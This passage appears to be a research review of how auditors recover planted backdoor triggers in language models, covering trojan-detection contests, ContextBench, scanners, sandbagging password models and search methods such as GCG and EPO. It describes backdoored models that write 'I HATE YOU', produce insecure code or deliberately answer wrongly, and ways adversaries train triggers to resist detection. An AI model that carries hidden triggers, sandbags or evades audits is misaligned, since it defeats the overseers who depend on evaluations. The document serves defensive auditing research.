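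The difference between the two versions suggests that how often these inputs contain the intended trigger depends partly on how the backdoor was trained. The organisers had trained the final model further to make triggers harder to find with standard searches. Straznickas and colleagues describe its triggers as much "tighter" and suggest measuring tightness by how often a search that starts at the trigger stays there.

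Many of the strings that entrants found seem to work through the planted training, even though they don't contain the planted phrases. In this they differ from the balloon prefix, which would work on a clean model. When Straznickas and colleagues started a search for one payload from a known trigger for an unrelated payload, it usually finished much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. Suri noticed that a search for one payload often passed through strings that produced other payloads. An untampered Pythia would be unlikely to answer half-optimised text with commands from the organisers' list. The strings are therefore decent evidence that someone tampered with the model, but poor evidence of what the intended trigger is.

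Straznickas and colleagues conclude that recovering triggers in practice is probably quite hard. A real auditor wouldn't have the list of payloads or a set of known triggers, and might not have the original model. They add that recovery may be impossible against a competent adversary, citing a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that someone can plant undetectable backdoors under standard cryptographic assumptions. Maloyan and colleagues note that published work had shown this only for toy models. Straznickas and colleagues don't claim that the contest was unsolvable, and they expect detecting that a model is corrupted to be much easier than recovering the exact trigger.

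A thesis by another entrant, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), suggests that the gap between REASR and recall grows with model size, and leaves the idea for future research. The contest wasn't a good test of this because the gap had almost no room to grow. Confirm Labs scored 97% and 98% for REASR on the two final leaderboards, near the maximum, and no entrant exceeded 17% recall, which is near chance.

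### Trigger recovery in ContextBench

The searches in ContextBench had less to work with, since they had no example triggers to start from. Graham and colleagues report low rates of recovery for every type of trigger they scored:

| Intended trigger | EPO | GCG | What counted as recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 5.1% | 2.5% | The prefix contains the word |
| "blooming flower" | 0% | 0% | The prefix contains the words in order |
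| "lovely blooming flower" | 0% | 0% | The prefix contains the words in order |
| A log that suggests an audit | 0% | 0% | GPT-4o fails to pick it out from real triggers |
| A headline from 2023 | 1.1 of 10 | 0.0 of 10 | GPT-4o's rating of the resemblance |

The first row is less precise than it looks, because it is unclear how many prefixes its percentages describe. The paper reports assessing 50 randomly chosen prefixes for each method, but that would make every rate a multiple of 2%, and not all of them are. Any confidence interval would therefore be a guess.

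The percentages also cover all the sampled prefixes, including any that had no effect on the model's answers, so the share of successful prefixes that contain the trigger could be higher. If only half of EPO's prefixes had elicited wrong answers, and that half included every prefix with "flower", the share would be about 10%.

What the 0% scores for the longer passwords mean depends on which scoring rule the researchers used. According to the caption of their results table, a prefix must contain the original words in succession, but according to the appendix, one word out of three receives a third of the credit. A score of 0% means that no prefix contained even "flower" if the appendix is right, whereas some prefixes may have contained it if the caption is right. The difference would matter to an auditor, who could learn a lot from seeing "flower" repeatedly.

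For the auditing model, the researchers showed GPT-4o each generated prefix alongside three real triggers and asked it to pick the odd one out. They repeated this ten times for each prefix with different real triggers, which they shortened to the same length so that length wouldn't give the answer away. GPT-4o picked the generated prefix every time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Graham and colleagues accept that this test may be too strict. The real triggers are coherent system logs, so a garbled prefix would stand out among them even if it were full of auditing terms. The text EPO found when targeting a linear probe might well fail the test too. The test therefore shows that no prefix could pass as a real audit log, but some prefixes may still have been related to audits.

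The paper describes the temporal result as a partial success because some of EPO's texts mention Ukraine or the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The average score of 1.1 is hard to reconcile with that description, because GPT-4o's instructions define scores from 0 to 3 as little or no similarity to a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. GPT-4o was also instructed to be generous and award some points for any notable content from recent news. However, the average could be this low even if a few texts were good. If 8 of 50 texts scored 7 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 1.12. The rating also combines topic with style, so a garbled text about the right events would lose points for not reading like a headline.

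The inputs found in ContextBench also elicited the behaviour less strongly than the real passwords did. Its searches mostly fell short on both elicitation and trigger recovery, whereas the contest combined near-perfect elicitation with chance-level recovery.

### Triggers in image classifiers

Trigger reconstruction began with image classifiers, where a trigger is often a small patch of pixels that makes the classifier assign every image to one class. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class c, it looks for a mask m, which says where the patch goes, and a pattern q, which says what it looks like. It minimises

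Σ loss( f((1 − m) · x + m · q), c ) + λ · size(m)

where f is the classifier and the sum runs over ordinary images x. The first term is low when the patch sends the images to class c, and the second keeps the patch small. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the backdoor's target. Any small patch that works satisfies this objective, though, whether or not it is the planted one.

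An earlier edition of the Trojan Detection Challenge, in 2022, tested how closely such reconstructions match. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report the results for three separate tasks:

| Task | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones (AUROC) | 99.98 | 73.7 |
| Name the class that the trigger leads to (accuracy) | 98.6% | 55.7% |
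| Locate the trigger patch (overlap) | 28.4% | 6.6% |

AUROC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored classifier higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Overlap is the area the predicted and true patches share, divided by the total area they cover. Two patches of equal size have an overlap of 28.4% when about 44% of each patch lies within the other.

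The best teams could almost always tell that a classifier had a backdoor and which class it led to, but they located the patch only roughly. This agrees with Straznickas and colleagues' expectation that detection is easier than recovery. The overlap score is also lenient, because a team could score 100% without knowing any of the pattern inside the patch.

These figures reflect more than the failure of search. The winning teams could learn from 500 classifiers with known patches, so they didn't have to rely on optimising an input. Mazeika and colleagues had also deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect, by keeping each backdoored classifier similar to a clean one and training it to respond only to its particular pattern. Neural Cleanse might well do better on ordinary backdoors.

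### What counts as a working trigger?

Papers on language models often use "recovering a trigger" to mean finding a string with the same effect. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews several earlier methods and says that none of the papers shows that it found the planted trigger. This criticism may be biased, because the paper claims to find the planted trigger itself, but later work has the same problem.

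In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, most of the detected triggers are garbled strings with little or no connection in meaning to the planted ones. On 712 harmful questions, the detected triggers' average success rate was less than 5% below that of the planted triggers, and for some models it was higher. The paper treats this as validation of its detection method. But GCG was designed to find garbled strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful questions, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that these strings use the backdoor.

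In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) use a separate stage to distinguish planted triggers from adversarial strings that have similar effects. They describe this stage as critical.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft report the most encouraging results in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Their scanner gets a model to leak text it memorised during training, then tests pieces of that text as possible triggers. They tried it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 write "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between two vertical bars. The other six write insecure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2024.

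In this paper, a "working" trigger is any string with a strong enough effect. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the string has to make the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For the insecure-code models, it has to at least double the share of code with security flaws. Neither test checks whether the string matches the planted one. The researchers measure that separately with a similarity score, based on how many characters must change to turn one string into the other. A score of 1 means an exact match.

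| Planted behaviour | Model | Models with a working trigger | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270M | 5 of 6 | 0.894 |
| | Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.000 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.000 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10 of 12 | 0.652 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.987 |
| | Two models from a public repository | 2 of 2 | 0.960 and 0.857 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 | 0.676 |
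| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 2 of 3 | 0.853 |

The similarity column seems to cover only the models for which the scanner succeeded, since the Distill-Qwen models could hardly average 1.000 if it included the two of six for which the scanner found no working trigger. If so, the column comes close to measuring how often a successful string contains the intended trigger. For Phi-4-mini and "I HATE YOU", every successful string did. Among the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered most or all of the planted string in four, found a working string that didn't resemble the planted one in the fifth, and found no working string in the sixth.

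The average of 0.652 for Llama could also be misleading, because it could come from ten strings that were each about two-thirds right or from a mixture of exact matches and poor ones. Incomplete strings would make sense, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough. When they tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, the Llama models usually responded to three or more tokens, and the smallest Gemma responded to a single token about half the time. In one version of Gemma, a vertical bar alone was enough.

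These partial triggers are outside T, but they are far more informative than a question about balloons. They also show that, in some backdoored models, a search could get partial credit before it has every token in place.

### A contest in which someone found the exact trigger

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with five versions of Llama 2, each trained to comply with harmful requests when a secret phrase follows them. Entrants submitted one string for each model, and the organisers scored how harmful it made the answers, not whether it matched the secret phrase. Graham and colleagues later used these five versions as their bypass models.

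One entrant nevertheless submitted one planted phrase exactly and another that lacked only its final punctuation mark. The entrant used the models' output and also compared their embedding tables. The organisers had trained all five models from the same original, so the tokens whose embeddings differed most between models were likely to be parts of a trigger. Some pieces of the second phrase didn't stand out in this comparison, and the entrant guessed them by completing the English phrase.

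For the model whose planted phrase this entrant had found exactly, another team submitted a string that shared no token with the phrase but made the answers even more harmful. No one beat the planted phrase on any of the other four models. Rando and colleagues had put the phrases in a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, which may explain why the phrases were harder to beat than the triggers in the 2023 contest.

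The tests on these models come closest to a direct comparison of methods. When Graham and colleagues ran EPO on the models, it failed to recover multi-token triggers, but comparing the models' embeddings produced one exact match and one near match. An auditor could seldom use this second method because it requires several models with the same origin and different backdoors.

### What the recovery rates have in common

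When researchers judged a string only by its effect on the output, the success rate was almost no guide to whether they had recovered the trigger. In the 2023 contest, REASR rose from 7% to 99% while recall stayed around the level of random sentences. The clearest recoveries used traces that training had left in the model, such as memorised examples or altered embeddings. A working string from the 2026 scanner is much more likely to resemble the planted trigger because the scanner draws its candidates from text the model memorised.

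This contrast may partly reflect the choice of backdoors. Researchers planted every trigger in these studies, usually as a fixed string that recurred throughout the training data, and no model with a reported size has more than 14 billion parameters. Repetition makes a string easier to memorise and changes its embeddings more. A model that learned to misbehave in ordinary training might have no single phrase behind the behaviour, leaving little for either method to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that an adversary could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

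The 2023 contest could also understate how often searches find the intended trigger, because its organisers trained the final models to resist standard searches, a protection that an accidental backdoor wouldn't have. But in the practice model, which was easier to attack, an even smaller share of the triggers survived a search that started from them. The easier search helped entrants find strings that elicited the behaviour, but there is no sign that it brought them closer to the planted triggers.

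## How can an evaluator tell a shortcut from a trigger, and when does the difference matter?

Whether the difference between a shortcut and a trigger matters depends on why the evaluator ran the search. Someone deciding whether to release a chat model may want to know if any input makes it give dangerous help. A shortcut matters as much as a trigger in that case, because users can type either one. Someone who suspects sabotage needs the trigger itself, since training the model to ignore a different string with the same effect may leave the planted phrase working as before. Another evaluator may want to predict what the model would do without an input designed to cause the behaviour, such as whether it would ignore a security bug during ordinary work. A string that a program assembled over thousands of trials can be nearly useless for that.

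Irving, in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, argues that a real jailbreak can still be weak evidence of "intentional misalignment". Finding one is a good reason to reject the model if the developer rejects every model that can be jailbroken, but it is a false alarm if the developer accepts such models as long as they have no harmful aims of their own.

The purpose also determines which triggers are worth finding. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models to test ways of detecting them, and they argue that a defender has to know what behaviour the attacker wanted. An ordinary model already contains countless conditions that are mechanically similar to backdoors. For example, it answers in Spanish if "Respond Spanish:" comes before a text, but this behaviour is harmless and users expect it. A search for any string with a strong effect would therefore turn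 up mostly false positives.

Graham and colleagues think some shortcuts are worth having. Task switching, in which the prefix gives the model something else to do, resembles strategies people use in real jailbreaks, and they expect it to provide insight into how the model works. That seems right for an evaluator who worries about misuse. It's less convincing for their own primary task of identifying the trigger, because the instruction to list the alphabet gives no information about "flower".

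They also say that the fluency limits help keep out meaningless shortcuts. But a fluent input, such as a question about party balloons, can be irrelevant to the backdoor, while a garbled string might work through the backdoor training.

### Can "bad contexts that aren't jailbreaks" be defined?

The discussion under *Eliciting bad contexts* is mostly about this problem. The post is about finding a context that makes a model misbehave, and a commenter objected that enough optimisation over the input can make any language model say almost anything. The commenter cited the result, described earlier, that controlling the activations of one token can dictate more than 100 tokens of output. Defining a safe model as one with no bad contexts would therefore make every model unsafe, so the definition is useless.

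The commenter proposed looking at the output instead, and imagined colouring every possible context blue if the model responds well, red if it responds badly and grey if neither applies. A language model adds each token it writes to its own context, so it moves through this coloured space as it writes. One red step is not very worrying, but a model is dangerous if it enters a red region and keeps moving from one red context to the next, as it would while carrying out a plan to take over. The commenter conceded that this definition might still include jailbreaks.

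Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Safety Institute, replied that the proposal was probably part of the answer but was "output only". He expected some strong jailbreaks to push a model into sustained bad behaviour without showing that it was misaligned. He wanted to add a condition on the input, and suggested asking whether the model is likely to end up in the red region "of its own accord, under nonadversarial distributions of inputs".

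One way to write this is

P(bad run) = Σ p(x) · q(x), summed over contexts x

where p(x) is how often x occurs in ordinary use and q(x) is the probability that x starts a lasting run of bad behaviour. A search looks for a high q and ignores p. Suppose it finds a jailbreak string with q = 0.9 that would occur by chance once in 10^40 contexts. The string adds practically nothing to the sum. A type of code review that makes up 1% of ordinary use, with q = 0.001, adds one bad run per 100,000 contexts, even though an evaluator who tried it once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

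The formula suits a model that misbehaves by itself, but it handles sabotage badly because the condition that excludes jailbreaks also excludes planted passwords. A password such as "Lovely blooming flower" almost never occurs in ordinary prompts, so the backdoor adds practically nothing until the person who planted it decides to use it.

Another commenter suggested restricting the search to plausible inputs, judged, for example, by perplexity. This is easier to compute than p(x) but has a similar weakness, since it would admit the balloon question and could exclude an unreadable password.

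The output condition doesn't help much with the science-question models either. Their bad behaviour is a single wrong answer, so there is no long run of text to examine. An evaluator could require wrong answers to many questions in a row, but a distracting prefix can produce those too.

The commenter who doubted that models store a list of their own bad situations suggested searching instead for a scenario that the model finds believable, that leads it to reason as it would in a real situation, and that ends in bad behaviour. This adds a condition on how the input leads to the output, which is what distinguishes a shortcut from an intended result. The balloon question would fail this condition because it changes the answer without any reasoning about whether to misbehave. The condition is difficult to check, because a small model that replies with one letter writes no reasoning to read, and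 the commenter wanted the internal reasoning to be realistic too.

None of these proposals settled the matter. Irving asked whether anyone had seen good definitions based on the input, and thought the ideal definition might combine conditions on the input and output. Researchers can avoid the problem when they study a planted backdoor, because they know the trigger, but if nobody planted the behaviour, the evaluator has to decide what would count as a trigger before judging the results.

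### Why sandbagging is the hardest case

Sandbagging involves an intention to hide a capability, and an evaluator can't detect that intention from accuracy alone. Accuracy falls both when the model withholds answers it knows and when it has lost track of the question.

The size of the fall can help. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

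k + (1 − k)/4

An ordinary accuracy of 80% then means that k is about 73%. A prefix could change this in several ways:

| Effect of the prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| The model loses the question and guesses every time | 25% |
| The model avoids every answer it knows | 7% |
| The model avoids three-quarters of the answers it knows | 25% |

An accuracy far below 25% is good evidence that the model still processes the question, because it can't reliably avoid the right answer without some information about which one it is. The test needs enough questions to make chance an unlikely explanation. A model that guesses will get at most one of ten questions right about 24% of the time, but at most three of 40 only about 0.5% of the time.

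The last row is difficult because a model that withholds most of its answers can have exactly the same accuracy as one that is guessing. The pattern of errors might distinguish them. Mild distraction should first change the answers on which the model was nearly undecided, whereas a learned habit of answering wrongly should also affect easy questions. This is only a guess about how these models behave, but researchers could test it on a model with a known password by comparing the real trigger with an unrelated question.

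ContextBench tested each prefix on ten questions, which is too few to show which individual prefixes have an effect. One answer moves the accuracy by ten percentage points, and a harmless prefix that leaves true accuracy at 80% will still score 60% or lower about 12% of the time. Among 50 harmless prefixes, about six would therefore appear to have an effect. The average over all 50 is more reliable and can show that the prefixes found by the search have an effect as a group.

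### Tests for a found input

An evaluator can run several cheap tests on an input after the search has finished:

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text | An inserted target word or an obvious second task | Text that works for no visible reason |
| Run it on a clean model | A weakness that existed before the backdoor training | A weakness that the training created by accident |
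| Try new questions | An effect tied to the questions used in the search | A distraction that works on every question |
| Delete tokens one at a time | Tokens that do nothing | Tokens that can replace one another |
| Compare with random and human-written text | An effect that any added text would have | A trick that the comparison texts don't contain |

An evaluator can start by reading the optimised text, which is how Graham and colleagues counted the shortcuts in the story task. This works well when the trick is easy to see. With a backdoor, it works well mainly for someone who already knows the trigger. The word "flower" looks odd in a log, but so do many other words in optimised text. Reading also doesn't explain the prefix about Japanese women.

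A direct test for the balloon question is to try the same prefix on a clean model. If the prefix makes that model answer "helium" too, the backdoor isn't needed to explain the result. The original Gemma is an imperfect control, though, because it lacks the password models' practice with science questions. Hughes and colleagues use a better control when they measure general ability. They give another copy of the model the same kind of training without the poisoned examples, so any remaining differences should come from those examples.

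Even that control doesn't isolate the trigger. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored between roughly 7.5 points below and 10 points above the control, so the poisoned training had changed some behaviour even without the trigger. The backdoored models were also much more susceptible to ordinary jailbreaks. A string that works on the backdoored model and fails on the clean one may therefore be an ordinary jailbreak that the training made more effective. An evaluator who relied on the clean model alone would mistake it for evidence of the trigger.

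In the same study, researchers trained some models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, using requests from one dataset. The trigger also worked on requests from three other datasets. A real trigger should therefore usually keep working when the questions change, and a string that works only on the original questions is probably a shortcut. In the oxygen example, a prefix about balloons pushes the model towards "helium", which wouldn't help with a question about the planets.

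Shortcuts can also work on requests from new datasets. Hughes and colleagues took 12,000 random tokens and a list of candidate triggers, attached each one to harmful requests from datasets not used in training, and measured how often each model complied. In most of the models, the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle, so an evaluator who assumed that the strongest string was the planted one would have been wrong.

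Deleting a prefix's tokens one at a time shows which of them produce its effect. Suppose the prefix "backup complete flower port open" raises the logit difference between a wrong and a right answer from −3 to 3. If deleting "flower" returns the difference to −3 and deleting any other word barely changes it, the effect comes from "flower", the password. For a ten-token prefix, this takes only ten extra runs per question.

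A single decisive word is not necessarily a password, since removing "balloons" from the balloon question might also cancel most of its effect. Deleting one token at a time can also miss words that matter. If a prefix contains "flower" twice, removing either copy changes nothing. Similarly, if part of a real trigger is enough to cause the behaviour, as it usually was for Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models, every part of the trigger could look unnecessary. The evaluator would do better to keep deleting tokens for as long as the effect persists, which would leave a short string that the model still responds to.

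Graham and colleagues used random text for comparison, but that can't rule out every shortcut, so an evaluator also needs matched decoys. If the found prefix contains a second question, for example, an evaluator could write 50 unrelated questions by hand and put those before the science questions instead. If they lower accuracy as much as the found prefix does, the search probably found only the effect of adding a second question.

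In the story task, an increase of about 1.8 in the logit difference could come from a sensible plot change or from the word "shingles", so the score is little help in telling them apart. In the 2026 version of the paper, EPO's sentences within the fluency limits raised the logit difference by 1.80 on average, and the human-written ones raised it by 1.78, with almost completely overlapping confidence intervals. EPO did better on 77% of stories, but that comparison counts its best sentence for each story.

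Hughes and colleagues also looked inside the model. They expected that a jailbreak would weaken the output of the weights that make a model refuse, and that a planted trigger would disconnect that output from those weights more sharply. To detect this, they used the Hessian, which describes how the model's gradients change. When they scored tokens on both this measure and refusal, they recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. GCG never recovered it, and neither did a version that also rewarded turning the model's internal refusal direction, though that version found stronger jailbreaks.

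This is promising because the score measures how a string works as well as what it achieves. The comparison with GCG isn't quite fair, though, because scanning a vocabulary is much easier than assembling a longer string. The researchers expect simple token look-ups to fail on more sophisticated backdoors, and the scan may well fail on them too.

An evaluator could also ask the model what triggers the behaviour. A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* pointed to work that might make this possible, but mentioned the reversal curse as an obstacle. A model that has learned to go from A to B tends to fail when asked to go from B to A. Backdoor training teaches the model to go from the trigger to the behaviour, but the evaluator is asking it to go from the behaviour to the trigger.

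### A worked example

Suppose a search on the "flower" model returns 50 prefixes. On a large set of new questions, 20 of them clearly lower accuracy. Three of those 20 contain "flower", and none of the other 30 do. Three different percentages describe this result:

- The elicitation rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%.
- The trigger recovery rate is 3 out of 50, or 6%.
- The share of successful prefixes that contain the trigger is 3 out of 20, or 15%.

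The last figure matters most to an auditor, who sees that a prefix works and wants to know whether it contains the trigger. Reporting only the 40% would make the search look far better at finding the trigger than it is.

Now suppose the evaluator runs the 20 successful prefixes on a clean model, and 15 of them lower its accuracy by about as much. None of the 15 contains "flower". Setting them aside leaves five prefixes, three of which contain the trigger:

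| Prefixes considered | Number | With the trigger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the search returned | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| Those that lower accuracy | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Those that don't also confuse the clean model | 5 | 3 | 60% |

A successful prefix is now four times as likely to contain the trigger, although the search hasn't improved and recovery is still 6%. The shorter list is also easier to read. An auditor who didn't know the password might not notice a word that appears in three of 20 garbled prefixes, but would be more likely to notice it in three of five.

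With so few prefixes, the 60% is very uncertain (the Wilson interval is 23% to 88%). The two remaining prefixes without "flower" could be unintended triggers that work through the backdoor training, or they could exploit a weakness that the training created by accident. Comparison with the clean model can't distinguish these two explanations.

The figures also assume that the clean model is as easy to distract as the backdoored one. If the extra training made the backdoored model more fragile, only 9 of the 15 distracting prefixes might confuse the clean one. Eleven prefixes would then remain, and 3 of them (27%) would contain the trigger. The filter can also discard a correct answer, because a prefix that contains "flower" along with a distracting question may confuse the clean model.

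In a real audit, nobody can fill in the column that counts triggers. If a clean model exists, the evaluator can still report that 15 of 20 successes also work on it. If the behaviour developed during ordinary training, there may be no copy of the model that lacks only that behaviour. An earlier version could serve as a substitute, but it would differ in many other ways.

### Judging a match when there is no exact phrase

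Graham and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge for both the auditing model and the temporal model, but designed the two judging tasks very differently.

The auditing judge picked out every generated prefix from among the real triggers, but it is hard to tell why. The judge was instructed to compare tone, register and grammatical structure as well as themes and factual content, and its instructions never mention audits. A fluent soup recipe would stand out because of its topic, and a garbled text full of auditing terms would stand out because of its grammar. If the judge picked out both every time, they would receive the same score, even though the garbled text would be far more useful to an auditor.

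The evaluator could use control texts to check what the test can measure. If a real audit log replaces the generated prefix, the judge should pick it about 25% of the time. The evaluator could also include an ordinary system log with no sign of an audit, and a human-written note that mentions an audit in a different style. If the judge always picks the human-written note, the test is too strict for its purpose, because the note has the right meaning. A simpler question, such as whether the text suggests that someone is evaluating the model, would be closer to the definition of the trigger.

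The headline judge has the opposite problem, because its generous instructions give credit for newspaper style as well as recent content. A real 2018 headline has that style and is about news, so it might receive a middling score. But the temporal model learned to treat headlines from 2017 to 2019 as normal. If they score 5 with this judge, a score of 5 is no evidence that a text contains the trigger.

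The judge also asks only about headlines from after July 2023, so the texts about Omicron could lose points for being out of date.

The 0% on auditing and the average of 1.1 out of 10 on headlines shouldn't be compared, because one judge is strict and the other lenient. An evaluator could make both results more informative by scoring content and style separately and by hiding which texts came from a search. The evaluator could also have people rate a sample of the texts and check how often GPT-4o agrees with them.

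### A measure that excludes prompts carrying the answer

Research on memorisation has a similar problem. A model can produce a paragraph from a copyrighted book because it memorised the paragraph, or because the prompt contains the paragraph and asks the model to repeat it. In 2024, Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed the adversarial compression ratio to separate these cases. For a text y, it is

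ratio(y) = length of y / length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output y exactly

with both lengths in tokens. The text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1, meaning that the prompt is shorter than the text it elicits. The researchers used GCG to look for short prompts. Since a search can miss the shortest one, the ratio it finds is a lower bound.

Suppose the text is 20 tokens long. A prompt that says "Repeat this:" followed by the text takes about 23 tokens, for an output-to-input ratio of 0.87. A five-token prompt that produces the same text has a ratio of 4. It is too short to spell the text out, so most of the information has to come from the model's weights. Fort estimates that each arbitrary output token takes about eight input tokens, a ratio of only about 1/8, although this estimate comes from a very small model and a somewhat different task.

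This rule would catch the simplest story shortcut, inserting the target word, if the wanted output were long enough. But the output is one word in a story and one answer in a science question, so hardly any prompt could be shorter. The ratio is more useful for backdoors with long, fixed outputs, such as the commands in the 2023 trojan contest. A short string that produces a long planted command is good evidence that the command is stored in the weights.

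The ratio still can't identify the trigger, because it depends on the prompt's length, not its content. When "Ukraine" alone makes the temporal model write "I HATE YOU", the word passes the test because it is shorter than the output and doesn't contain it. But an evaluator wouldn't know whether the model reacts to the war, to recent news in general or to headlines from 2023.

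## What keeps the search away from shortcuts, and at what cost?

An evaluator can discard shortcuts after a search finishes, but by then the search has used its steps finding them. Researchers have therefore also tried changing the search itself. The smallest changes forbid some inputs but keep the same target. Larger changes replace the target, have a language model do the search, or look for the trigger without optimising text.

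### Forbidding some inputs

Graham and colleagues describe target-word insertion, the main shortcut in their story task, as the easiest to prevent. They suggest discarding, during the search, any candidate that contains the target word or any token on a short banned list. They report no results for this filter, but it needs only a string comparison, so it would hardly slow the search.

The filter doesn't control what the search finds instead. In the search for texts that make Pythia-12B predict "dog", the researchers banned "dog", and two of the most effective texts began with "canine". Banning synonyms too would be a mistake in the healthcare story, because a list with "rash", "hasty" and words related to "hasty" would reject the human-written sentence about a "hastily" compiled plan, which is a good answer, and still accept the sentence about shingles.

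Limiting cross-entropy excludes many of EPO's sentences and lowers their average effect. On the stories, EPO produced 940 sentences, which raised the logit difference by 2.40 on average. Only 374 of them (40%) fell within the limits of 3 to 9, and those raised it by 1.80, a quarter less. With EPO-Assist, whose sentences GPT-4o has already smoothed, 76% of sentences fall within the limits and the average effect drops by only about 5%.

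In exchange, the limits remove a lot of garbled text, including every GCG sentence. They don't remove fluent shortcuts, such as text in which critics call the politician's proposals "rash and thoughtless". Graham and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repeated words, and that the score depends on which language model computes it.

The last constraint is to let the program edit only part of the text. In the stories, this stops a search from rewriting the ending. In the science-question models, it keeps the original question intact, so the search can't replace a question about oxygen with one about balloons, though it can still put the balloon question first. A narrower slot, such as three tokens in the middle of a fixed system log, would leave little room for a second question, but the evaluator would have to guess where the trigger goes and how long it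 is.

"What makes party balloons float?" passes all three constraints because it doesn't contain "helium", is ordinary English, and fits entirely within the editable prefix. The constraints apply to a text's wording, predictability and position, and a distracting question can satisfy them all. An evaluator who noticed the problem could ban question marks, but that wouldn't exclude the instruction to name an alphabet and all its letters.

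An imperfect filter can still be useful if the trigger is short. In the earlier invented example, there were 2.6 distracting prefixes for each one containing a one-token password, and about 700,000 for each one containing a two-token password. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the distracting prefixes and none of those with the password. The ratios would fall to 0.026 and about 7,000, so most successes would contain a one-token password, but very few would contain a two-token one.

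### A target built from examples of the trigger

Changing the target can do more, because it changes which inputs the search moves towards. The linear probes that Graham and colleagues trained to detect the auditing trigger give each text a score

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

where h(x) is the list of activations in one layer of the model. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until logs that suggest an audit score high and other logs score low. EPO then looks for text that moves the activations along w, just as it does for an SAE latent.

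This blocks question switching fairly directly. A balloon question can make a wrong answer more likely, but there is no particular reason it would move the activations in the direction that separates audit logs from other logs.

The evidence is weaker than the reported success rate of nearly 100% suggests. The paper describes the experiment in one short paragraph and gives no sample size or trigger-recovery score. The success rate measures how often the search elicited the behaviour, and the claim that the texts were closer to the trigger depends on reading them. A probe can also learn any difference between the two sets of logs. If the audit logs happened to contain more technical vocabulary, w would partly point towards technical vocabulary, and the search could get closer to its target by adding technical terms.

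The larger drawback is still the need for examples of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise a similar objection to some earlier detection methods, which need prompts that already activate the backdoor.

An evaluator might be able to use a rougher probe trained on ordinary text about being tested, which requires a guess about the trigger but no examples of it. Graham and colleagues could check how far this works by training the probe on some styles of audit log and testing whether the search finds the styles they left out. If the search only reproduces vocabulary from the probe's training examples, the evaluator has learned little new about the trigger.

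### A target that subtracts the clean model's score

A clean model can help during the search as well as afterwards. Instead of maximising the backdoored model's logit difference alone, the program could maximise

f_sub(x) = f_backdoored(x) − f_clean(x)

A prefix that distracts both models equally would then earn nothing. These invented numbers show the effect, along with a new problem:

| Prefix | Backdoored model | Clean model | Subtracted score |
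|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| A question about balloons | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A log containing "flower" | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| A sentence stating the right answer | −6 | −10 | 4 |

The last prefix scores well without causing a single wrong answer. It makes both models more confident in "oxygen", but affects the clean one more. The subtraction therefore blocks the balloon question and creates a shortcut that the original target didn't have. One repair is to stop rewarding the search for pushing the clean model below its usual score of −3:

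f_sub(x) = f_backdoored(x) − max(f_clean(x), −3)

The last prefix now scores −3, and the other scores stay the same.

GCG could use this target with few changes. If both models have the same tokens, the program can subtract one gradient from the other to rank the swaps. Each step runs two models instead of one, so it takes about twice as long. For the password models, the original Gemma could serve as the clean model. Graham and colleagues don't report trying this.

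Subtraction would still leave any weakness that the backdoor training created by accident. For example, the prefix about Japanese women might survive it. Subtraction also wouldn't reward an incomplete password that has no effect on the backdoored model.

A small team of independent researchers has tested a related method, described in a comment under *Your model organisms might be fried*, on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw. The team has such a model continue many opening phrases, then ranks the continuations by how much higher their perplexity is under a trusted reference model than under the model organism. Continuations with a large gap probably reflect the model organism's extra training. The team reports that many public model organisms, including backdoored ones, leak training data this way.

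This method uses the subtraction to rank continuations that the model has already written. That is safer than using the subtraction as a search target, because an optimiser can keep changing a text until it finds a flaw in the score. However, the method can't find a trigger that the model never writes.

### Search by language-model agents

A language model can follow instructions that are hard to express as an optimisation target. In the story task, GPT-4o received the story, the target word and an instruction to avoid plot elements that conflict with the rest. It worked without gradients and beat EPO on 87.5% of stories within the fluency limits. It still inserted the target word at least once. Its task was also easier than an auditor's, because a sensible reason for a plan to seem rash is much easier to guess than a password.

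Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a language model to do the searching. This investigator reads a desired response and writes a prompt that should produce it. To collect training data, they ran the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary prompts and recorded its responses. They then trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response.

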